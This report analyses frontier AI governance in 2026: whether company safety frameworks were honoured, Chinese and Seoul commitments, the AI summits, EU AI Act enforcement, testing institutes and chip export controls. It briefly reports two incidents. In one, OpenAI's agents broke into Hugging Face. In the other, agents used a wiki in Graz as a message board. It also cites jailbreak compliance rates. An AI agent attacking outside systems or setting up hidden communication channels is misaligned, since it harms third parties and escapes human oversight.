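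Their new position makes each company's safety depend on the others, including those in China. If every developer will relax its rules when a rival does, the least careful one sets the standard for all. The three Chinese signatories have no public frameworks, so an American company can easily say that a competitor lacks equivalent safeguards. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they would support a pause, but only if developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms everyone could verify.

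### Have companies acted on their frameworks?

OpenAI provided the clearest test of these promises in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for models at that level even during development. Eleven days later, the company said it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also tightened the limits on what models could reach from inside its research systems.

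This is good evidence that a framework can affect a company's decisions, because OpenAI published an unwelcome finding about its own product and delayed expensive work. But the pause also followed another OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, which might have led to the same decision without a framework. Within two weeks of finding the danger, OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was doing so because its models were reaching levels it had described years earlier. OpenAI had written the rule and judged whether the model met it, and it later released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

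Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to put Mythos Preview on general sale was at least as cautious, but it is weak evidence that safety frameworks work. The company held the model back because of its hacking ability, a danger for which the company's framework had no threshold. Williams and Freund note that the version of the framework then in force had dropped its references to cyber operations.

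For most other promises, the evidence comes from the companies. The Future of Life Institute lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as "substantially implemented", and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's entry relies on its answers to a survey. The label is also a poor guide to how strict a framework is. Meta received it just after replacing its promise to stop with a promise to add mitigations, which is easier to implement.

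Outside testing often finishes too late to inform the decisions it is meant for. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing was complete only after the company had used the model widely internally. Under Commitment I, companies agreed to assess their models before deployment and, as appropriate, during training. OpenAI can argue that internal use is not deployment, but a model can affect other companies before its release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before the model behind them was on sale.

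Outside reviewers could check more of these promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes three ways to do it. A reviewer could grade each promise as written, which is simple but leaves a lot to interpretation when the promise is vague. The company could instead turn its promises into specific controls, such as a rule on who must approve a release, and the reviewer would check each one. The third way is to rate how mature the company's processes are. Anthropic has promised an annual outside review of its main procedural commitments, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies zero even for internal audit.

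### What Chinese companies promised in December 2024

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent did not sign at Seoul, but they and a dozen other Chinese companies, including Zhipu AI, signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which has close ties to the Chinese government, published the text. The six commitments overlap with the Seoul text but omit its most demanding parts.

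| Chinese commitment | Closest match in the Seoul text | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Create safety teams and manage risks throughout a model's life | I and VI | No thresholds for intolerable risk |
| Test models for safety, including by attacking them to find weaknesses | I | No promise to halt after a bad result |
| Protect training data and users' data | None | Seoul is about severe risks, not privacy |
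| Secure the software and hardware that AI runs on | III | Seoul focuses on the weights of unreleased models |
| Be more open about models' abilities, limits and safety practices | VII | No framework to publish by a deadline |
| Study the safety of newer systems, such as agents and robots | V | Seoul asks for investment in keeping its own commitments |

An article from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued that Chinese companies were converging with Western ones on AI promises. That is fair for testing, internal organisation and openness, but the Chinese text has no equivalent of commitments II and IV, under which a company decides in advance what would make it stop. The text therefore gives an American developer no assurance that a Chinese rival would halt at a dangerous level, although American frameworks now give little assurance that American companies would either.

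Chinese developers could reply that their government sets their limits. China has binding rules on generative AI, and the Future of Life Institute says that Z.ai's rating largely reflects this regulation. The institute's reviewers described leaving everything to the government as "complete passivity" towards the most extreme risks. But Z.ai told the institute that it has an internal strategy for those risks, and its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. No leader of an American developer in the index signed it. A missing framework is therefore poor evidence of what a Chinese company's leaders believe, but foreign governments cannot tell what the company would do without one.

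### Were the promises empty, or did they lead to law?

The record supports the sceptics on the hardest promise to keep, which was to stop developing or deploying a model if its risks were too high. Companies published documents, which takes little effort, but backed away from the promise to stop once it seemed they might have to. Several also wrote exceptions into their frameworks that depend on what competitors do, although the text they had signed contains none.

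The case for voluntary promises is that they prepared the way for binding rules. When the companies signed, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said regulation would have to accompany the commitments, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said they helped "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Williams and Freund write that frameworks became a foundation for California's law SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

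The Seoul summit deserves only part of the credit, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks and the EU had already agreed its AI Act. But nine other companies have published frameworks since, several just before the Paris deadline. Legislators find it easier to require something that most of the industry already does, since no company can then argue that it is impossible. The summit plausibly made frameworks common enough to put into law, though California might have acted anyway.

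The laws also share a weakness with the commitments, because companies still write much of what binds them. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would violate SB 53. A company that fears a fine has a reason to make its framework vaguer, and it can revise a promise instead of breaking it. Anthropic now keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so a regulator enforcing that document may not be enforcing the voluntary policy. The EU code goes further than the American laws because its signatories agree to proceed only if they find a model's risks acceptable, but each company still proposes its own criteria.

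The laws have changed which foreign governments are entitled to information. The US state laws require developers to report serious incidents to American authorities, not foreign ones, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The EU receives frameworks and incident reports under its own rules. Britain has no comparable law, so it has only the "trusted actors" clause in the Seoul commitments.

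## What have developers done at the AI summits and in other international processes?

The leading American developers sent their chief executives to three of the four AI summits since 2023, but their promises there have become less demanding. At the first two summits, companies agreed to government testing and to written safety policies. At the fourth, in New Delhi in February 2026, they agreed to publish statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Developers also take part in several permanent processes between summits. Only the EU can punish a company for not cooperating, and only since August 2026.

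### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain called the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to discuss extreme risks from frontier models, such as loss of human control or help with making weapons. Beforehand, the government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Amodei and Elon Musk of xAI attended.

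Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The summit's main result for developers was a separate agreement on testing, which China did not join. According to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, countries and companies agreed that governments should test next-generation models before release, partly through new state-backed institutes. The agreement set no deadline and did not define how much access the testers should get, and most leading developers took months to act on it.

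At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments asked companies for written policies. The summit was smaller than Bletchley because national leaders and company heads met by video link, but it produced the most specific promises of the series, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Ten countries and the EU also agreed to connect their AI safety institutes in an international network.

### Paris

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda to jobs, the environment and access to computing power. President Macron wanted Europe to catch up with the United States and China. He announced €109 billion of planned private investment in French AI and promised simpler rules for business. Altman, Amodei and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended.

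The safety frameworks that developers promised at Seoul were also due by the Paris summit. Developers were otherwise asked to do little on safety at Paris, and they made no new joint promise. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity and said governments needed to act more urgently because AI was advancing so fast.

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Britain said the statement was unclear on global governance and did too little about threats to national security. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned Europe against excessive regulation. Within months, both governments had removed "safety" from the names of their testing institutes.

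### New Delhi

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in a developing country and by far the largest, with around 600,000 visitors. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Pichai attended, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi chaired a round table of chief executives. China was almost absent, partly because the summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year (Perrigo, 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, Time).

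Thirteen developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's account of the summit, names eleven of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. The commitments are voluntary and ask for two things:

- Each company will publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use its AI, by the time of the next summit, to help governments understand its effects on jobs and productivity.
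- Each company will improve its testing of models in different languages and cultures, especially those that developers have neglected.

The first commitment required little new work from some signatories, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published studies of this kind in 2025. The data could still be useful in crunch time, since a sudden rise in the use of AI for research would be an early sign of automation. But the companies choose what to count and how to group it, and a government would learn nothing from these figures about unreleased models.

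The second commitment is also useful for safety, because safeguards that work in English can fail in languages the developer rarely tests. Anthropic announced joint work on evaluations with three Indian organisations, including Adalat AI, which makes software for courts. Nobody can judge the companies' overall record before the 2027 summit.

Neither commitment covers severe risks. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune that people had discussed loss of control and national security "with greater urgency than ever" in the corridors, but that none of this reached the official outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risk, thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports both reactions.

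Altman told the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and Hassabis said that human-level AI could arrive within five years. But Perrigo describes the executives as "in dealmaking mode" and their speeches as mostly about India's economic potential. Amodei suggested that AI might raise India's growth rate to 25% a year, and conceded that this might sound absurd.

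The deals were large. OpenAI became the first customer of a new data centre business owned by Tata Consultancy Services, taking 100 megawatts of capacity with an option to expand to a gigawatt. Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru and partnered with the software company Infosys. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected over $200 billion of investment within two years. Some of the pledges cover much longer periods, including $110 billion over seven years from Reliance and $100 billion by 2035 from Adani, both Indian conglomerates. Companies had already announced others, such as Google's $15 billion data centre project.

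### How the agenda moved

Singh and colleagues counted references to "AI safety" in the four summit declarations. The table combines their counts with what companies agreed to.

| Summit | References to "AI safety" | Endorsed by | What companies agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU | Government testing before release |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 14 | 10 countries and the EU | Safety frameworks, thresholds and a promise to stop |
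| Paris, February 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No new joint safety promise |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 0 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Usage statistics and tests in more languages |

A word count is a crude measure, and the New Delhi declaration does discuss the security of AI systems. But the word "safety" seems to have disappeared even from the name of a safety project. One of the summit's working groups proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared store of testing tools for developing countries. The Asia Group lists a similar project among the summit's results as the Trusted AI Commons.

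India had its own reasons for changing the subject. Its officials wanted a summit about whether AI reaches farmers, patients and pupils, and about who controls the chips and data it needs. They also wanted developing countries to help write the rules, which countries with frontier developers had mostly written until then. Vaishnaw said that the company commitments put India at the forefront of a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance", according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026). Every host since Bletchley has also had an industry to promote, and companies announce investments more readily than they accept restrictions.

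The change of subject brought the United States back. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year after refusing the Paris one, although the White House official Michael Kratsios said at the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) infers that the US government may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing any formal international authority. China and Russia also endorsed the declaration, and a text that all three countries can sign will require very little of the companies based in them.

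Companies benefited from the move towards investment, but there is little evidence that they caused it. Amodei complained publicly that the Paris summit lacked urgency, and the host governments chose the themes. But the thirteen companies in New Delhi could have added a third commitment of their own, such as reporting dangerous incidents to the governments attending.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates plans to host in 2028. The Geneva summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". According to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), its two priorities are AI as a source of innovation and social progress, and the conditions for developing and using AI responsibly. The Swiss government expects to spend almost 6 million francs and says sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or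 the political results. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the European physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is leading preparations.

Gianotti's background would suit a proposal for Geneva from Singh and colleagues. They suggest that Switzerland open talks on an institution like CERN that would audit AI models for the whole world, because only big companies and a few governments can afford to test them. Getting access would be difficult, since developers already hesitate to show unreleased models to a single close ally. An international laboratory might do better to start with models already on sale or free to download.

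### Reports to the OECD

The Hiroshima process is named after the Japanese city where leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in 2023. That October they agreed a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that collects statistics and sets standards, opened a framework for companies to report how they apply the code.

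A participating developer fills in a seven-part questionnaire. The parts cover how it identifies risks, how it manages them and secures its models, what it tells the public, how it governs itself and handles incidents, how it labels AI-generated content, what safety research it funds, and how its work serves wider human interests. The developer sends its answers to the OECD, which publishes them so that readers can compare companies. Twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies.

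Developers face no penalty for ignoring the OECD's questionnaire, and the OECD does not audit the answers. Most of the questions are about a company's general practices, so a government would not learn from the answers that a particular model had become dangerous. The questionnaire is useful because companies from different countries get the same questions. The Asia Group expects signatories of the New Delhi commitments to report their progress through channels such as this one, which would put their answers in one place.

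### What the EU can require

The EU's AI Act is the only process here that binds foreign developers by law. It puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that every recent frontier model exceeds. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

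The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but developers must follow the Act whether or not they sign. The code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced ones. Under the safety chapter, a developer sends the EU's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each new model when the model goes on the market. It must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm.

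The code also requires developers to assign four responsibilities to named people or bodies: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing independent assurance that the system works. The framework must explain who has which responsibility, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). This helps the AI Office know whom to ask when something goes wrong.

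| Position on the code | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and 13 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | All Chinese developers |

The list of signatories comes from the September 2026 version of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It is shorter than in August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories, but no frontier developer has left it.

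The Commission says that signatories to the EU code of practice have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means. Signatories also sit on a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that observers expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration complained that the Commission was forcing American companies to sign.

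Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the EU's AI Code of Practice created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). xAI accepted the code's safety rules but called the rest "overreach", TechInformed reported. Both companies must still obey the whole Act, as must Chinese developers that offer models in the EU.

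For a year the rules applied without anyone to enforce them. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could investigate and punish violations only from 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explains. It can now:

- demand documents and information;
- test a model itself, or appoint someone to do so, and require the developer to give access;
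- order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it;
- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access or giving incomplete or misleading answers. It usually talks to the developer before ordering a measure, and the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes these powers and their first uses.

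Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August and sent additional ones to companies with systemic-risk models. More than 30 providers received questions. According to Cornelißen, most had not already been talking to the office informally. The Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among the recipients.

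### The first tests of the EU's powers

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents was already in force, but the European Commission could not yet fine anyone. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped to write the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from "a company blog post", according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

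The second incident became public in September, after the Commission had gained its powers. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from the company. The Act requires such reports "without undue delay". OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks, and the Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company met the requirement.

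On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the EU could recall models in extreme cases. No fine, restriction or recall had followed by early December, as far as is publicly known.

The Commission may lack the staff to use these powers fully. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the new enforcement team had 38 members. OpenAI can assign more engineers to a single model than the Commission has for all models. The research group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

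A developer can also avoid the EU's rules by not offering a model in the EU. Anthropic and OpenAI already limit their strongest hacking models to selected partners, and either could exclude Europe. Withholding a model on general sale would mean giving up a very large market, which is why developers take the threat of restriction seriously. But the Commission has the least influence over models that developers use only internally, which may be the most dangerous ones during crunch time.

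The law also lets the Commission demand access to a model on the EU market and fine a company that refuses, whereas the British government can only lobby when a developer withholds a model. The Commission has not yet used this power against Washington's wishes, and ENISA negotiated its access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### The network of testing institutes

The institutes' network, which lets government testers compare their methods, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In their first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 to find out why laboratories get different results for the same model. They did not need Meta's help because the model's weights can be downloaded.

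Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States replaced its own with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the institutes' international network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Singh and colleagues describe the institutes' work shifting from a wide range of harms, including bias, towards national security threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A developer near transformative AI loses little from this shift, because it most needs government testers for those threats. UK AISI's tests also became more demanding after the name change.

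Developers have no obligations to the network. They make agreements with individual institutes, and membership does not entitle Kenya or Canada to test a model that Britain has had access to. The network could still matter in an emergency if testers in ten places already trust one another's results, because they would then need to do less checking when one of them issued a warning.

### The United Nations and the International AI Safety Report

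The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly summary of the evidence. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 despite objections from the United States. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss the panel's work. Neither body can require developers to submit anything or punish them for not taking part.

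The first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, attracted several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for about 40 countries, asked for a process that gives companies, researchers and civil society a real role alongside governments. The UN's advantage is its membership, which includes China and all the countries that have no frontier developer. But a meeting of 170 countries is poorly suited to sharing confidential information, and the US government opposes giving the UN any authority over AI. China also promotes a separate AI organisation based in Shanghai.

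The *International AI Safety Report* is older than the UN panel and has a narrower subject. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts review the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. The report makes no policy recommendations. The US government backed the first full edition but not the second, which came out just before the New Delhi summit.

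Staff at several developers have commented on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, but developers have no duty to supply data, so Bengio's team depends heavily on what companies choose to publish. The report also goes out of date quickly because it is yearly. The February 2026 edition appeared two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model that changed many governments' view of AI and hacking.

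### The processes compared

| Process | Legal force | Developers taking part | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | None | Heads of the leading US developers at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi; 13 companies signed in New Delhi | Declarations and company promises |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | None | 20 organisations in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Published answers to a common questionnaire |
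| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act binding, with fines; code voluntary | All that offer models in the EU; 21 signed the whole code and xAI one chapter | Frameworks, model reports and incident reports to the AI Office |
| Network of institutes | None | None as members; some give single institutes access | Joint tests and shared methods |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | None | No formal role on the panel; may attend the Dialogue | Yearly scientific summary and meeting |
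| *International AI Safety Report* | None | Staff of several developers comment on drafts | Full reports, with shorter updates between them |

### Does participation prepare companies for a crisis, or protect them from regulation?

On a hopeful view, this activity builds working relationships and shared tests before anyone urgently needs them. The best evidence for this view is pre-release testing, which companies agreed to in principle at Bletchley and which British and American officials were doing within about a year. The agreement did not oblige any company to hand over a model, so personal contact with officials may have mattered as much as the text.

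The EU code is another example. It made companies write frameworks, and it created a procedure for reporting incidents, so OpenAI knew where to send its report about the Graz wiki. A developer that has filed one such report will file the next one faster. It could also send the same report to the British and Japanese institutes with almost no extra work, if its home government does not object. No developer is publicly known to have a policy of doing this.

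Sceptics reply that companies join these processes for publicity and to avoid stricter rules. The New Delhi summit supports the claim about publicity. The chief executives appeared in photographs with Modi, announced contracts and signed promises that omitted the dangers they had described in their own speeches. They promised usage statistics, which was a strange choice if Altman believed that superintelligence might be two years away.

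Meta signed the voluntary commitments in Seoul and New Delhi, which nobody enforces, but refused to sign the EU code, which a regulator uses to judge compliance with the AI Act. In July 2025, Mistral joined other European companies in asking the EU to postpone key parts of the act by two years, but it still signed the code within weeks.

Most frontier developers signed the code, including its safety chapter. xAI signed the safety chapter but not the copyright chapter, which suggests that it was more worried about copyright, which affects the cost of training data, than about the safety rules. Signing brings lighter scrutiny, which gives developers a self-interested reason to sign, but signatories still have to give regulators documents they would otherwise keep private.

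The claim that voluntary processes delay binding rules is harder to test. In the EU, they did not delay the rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act a month after the Bletchley summit, and its duties for these models took effect on schedule. A 2026 reform postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, but did not change the Commission's powers over model developers.

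Britain fits the sceptics' account better. Its government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models and has not done so. The companies voluntarily gave good access to their models, which made a law seem less urgent, at least until Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. But the government also wanted to attract investment and avoid a quarrel with Washington, so it might have delayed even if the companies had not cooperated.

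Governments other than the American and Chinese ones may have too little leverage to ask more of developers. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Time that frontier development is so concentrated in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China that there is no "forcing function" for a global conversation. The chip supply chain is less concentrated in those two countries, but Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea have not so far used their place in it to demand more from developers at a summit.

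Participation has therefore been most useful when it gave officials something specific, such as a model to test or an incident report to question, and least useful when developers only signed a declaration. A developer that wants the Geneva summit to matter could offer to run an emergency drill there with several governments, which would cost little and need no treaty. In the drill, the developer would report a dangerous model and officials would work out whom to call.

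Summits are also too rare to serve as a warning system. OpenAI's August 2026 warning about Astra came ten months before the Geneva summit. By Altman's estimate, the meetings in Geneva and the Emirates may be the only ones left before early superintelligence arrives. To hear such news in time, governments need a contact at the company who will answer year-round, and the company needs to know in advance what it is allowed to tell them.

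## Would chip export controls make the transition to advanced AI safer?

Chip export controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, and better enforcement would slow them more. But the delay makes the arrival of transformative AI safer mainly if American developers use the extra time for safety work. Controls help most if transformative AI arrives within two or three years. Over a longer period, Chinese factories may replace the missing chips, and a large stock of smuggled chips would make an agreement to slow down harder to verify.

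### What the rules allow in December 2026

To sell advanced AI chips to China, a company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. For the most powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, BIS refuses by default. The United States also restricts sales of chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security made an exception for Nvidia's previous-generation H200 and other chips of similar or lower power, and it now decides these applications case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the seller to certify that the exports will not delay American orders and that China will receive at most half as many of the chips as American customers do. An independent laboratory in the United States must also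 test samples from each shipment. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, and the United States charges a 25% tariff on them.

Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China at first, although Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China licensed its first imports in August, for ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

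Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, also reports that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. So for much of 2026, the Chinese government restricted the supply of this chip more than the American government did.

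The newest American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers rented computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that export controls do not cover cloud computing, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore rent time in a Malaysian data centre on chips it could not legally buy. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the bureau itself, says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule to stop companies from getting round the limits on chip sales this way.

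| What a company wants to do | Rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sell China chips more powerful than the H200 class | Licence required, and BIS presumes it will refuse |
| Ship H200s from the United States to China | Licence required, decided case by case |
| Sell advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company in another country | Licence required, and BIS presumes it will refuse |
| Sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Licence required, unless the buyer is American-owned and qualifies for an exclusion |
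| Supply chips to a data centre that rents a large amount of compute to Chinese companies | Licence required anywhere in the world |
| Supply chips to a data centre that rents them a smaller amount | The November rule adds no requirement |

In May 2026 BIS also issued guidance on Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad, which had been one of the main ways Chinese developers got chips outside China.

BIS defines a large amount of compute as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 760 H200s provide that much. Data centres that already rent more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Those that continue without one risk losing access to future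 chips.

The rule only partly closes the remote-access gap. A Chinese developer could rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres. That would be a poor way to train a frontier model, because the chips in a large training run must exchange data constantly, but it would work well enough for small experiments or for serving customers. The rule also applies only when the supplier knows how the data centre will use the chips, so a tenant that hides its Chinese owner could still rent them.

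### How could fewer chips in China make AI safer?

Anthropic's *2028*, a May 2026 essay on competition with China, is the most detailed case a frontier developer has made for chip export controls. Its argument has five steps.

1. Compute determines how good a model a developer can build.
2. China cannot make enough advanced chips, so its developers depend on American ones.
3. Chinese developers stay close to the frontier anyway, because they smuggle chips, rent them abroad and distil American models.
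4. If the United States and its allies stop these practices, American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028.
5. With a lead that long, American companies would feel less pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would be less afraid that safety rules would let China win.

Some of the evidence for the first two steps comes from China. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting more American chips "huge, really huge", and writes that leading Chinese developers say scarce compute is one of their main constraints. These executives have a reason to stress the shortage because they want to buy chips, while Chinese officials and state media have a reason to play it down because they call the controls futile. The executives are probably closer to the truth, because they have to run their companies with the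 chips they can get.

The fifth step is weaker because the leading American companies are so close together that each would still feel pressure from the others even if every Chinese developer were two years behind. Export controls can give the United States time, but American companies will use it for safety only if something also limits competition among them. Dario Amodei's autumn essays propose such limits. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the China-focused research firm Rhodium Group, summarises the combined argument that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need a speed limit, the United States can accept one only if China slows down as well.

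In the favourable scenario of Anthropic's May essay, the American lead is still growing in 2028, and democracies use their advantage to write the world's rules for AI. Giving up some speed for safety would shrink that lead, and the essay does not propose doing so. A reader who wants export controls for the sake of safety therefore has to add a plan for slowing down.

Export controls could also improve safety by slowing Chinese developers, even if American developers show no restraint. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published tests for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model,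 so slower Chinese progress would give defenders more time to prepare. This benefit is smaller if Chinese developers stop publishing their best weights, which Anthropic says they are starting to do.

### Do Anthropic's figures hold up?

Anthropic supports its argument with the roadmap estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It also cites a study estimating that the United States could have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

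The two numbers measure different things. If Huawei makes 4% of what Nvidia makes, Nvidia's output is 25 times as large. But Chinese developers also use other Chinese chips, American chips they bought before the controls or under licence, smuggled chips and rented ones, so their total compute is much closer to America's than Huawei's output suggests. The 11-fold figure covers the whole Chinese AI sector, but it is a forecast of what would happen if the United States tightened its rules.

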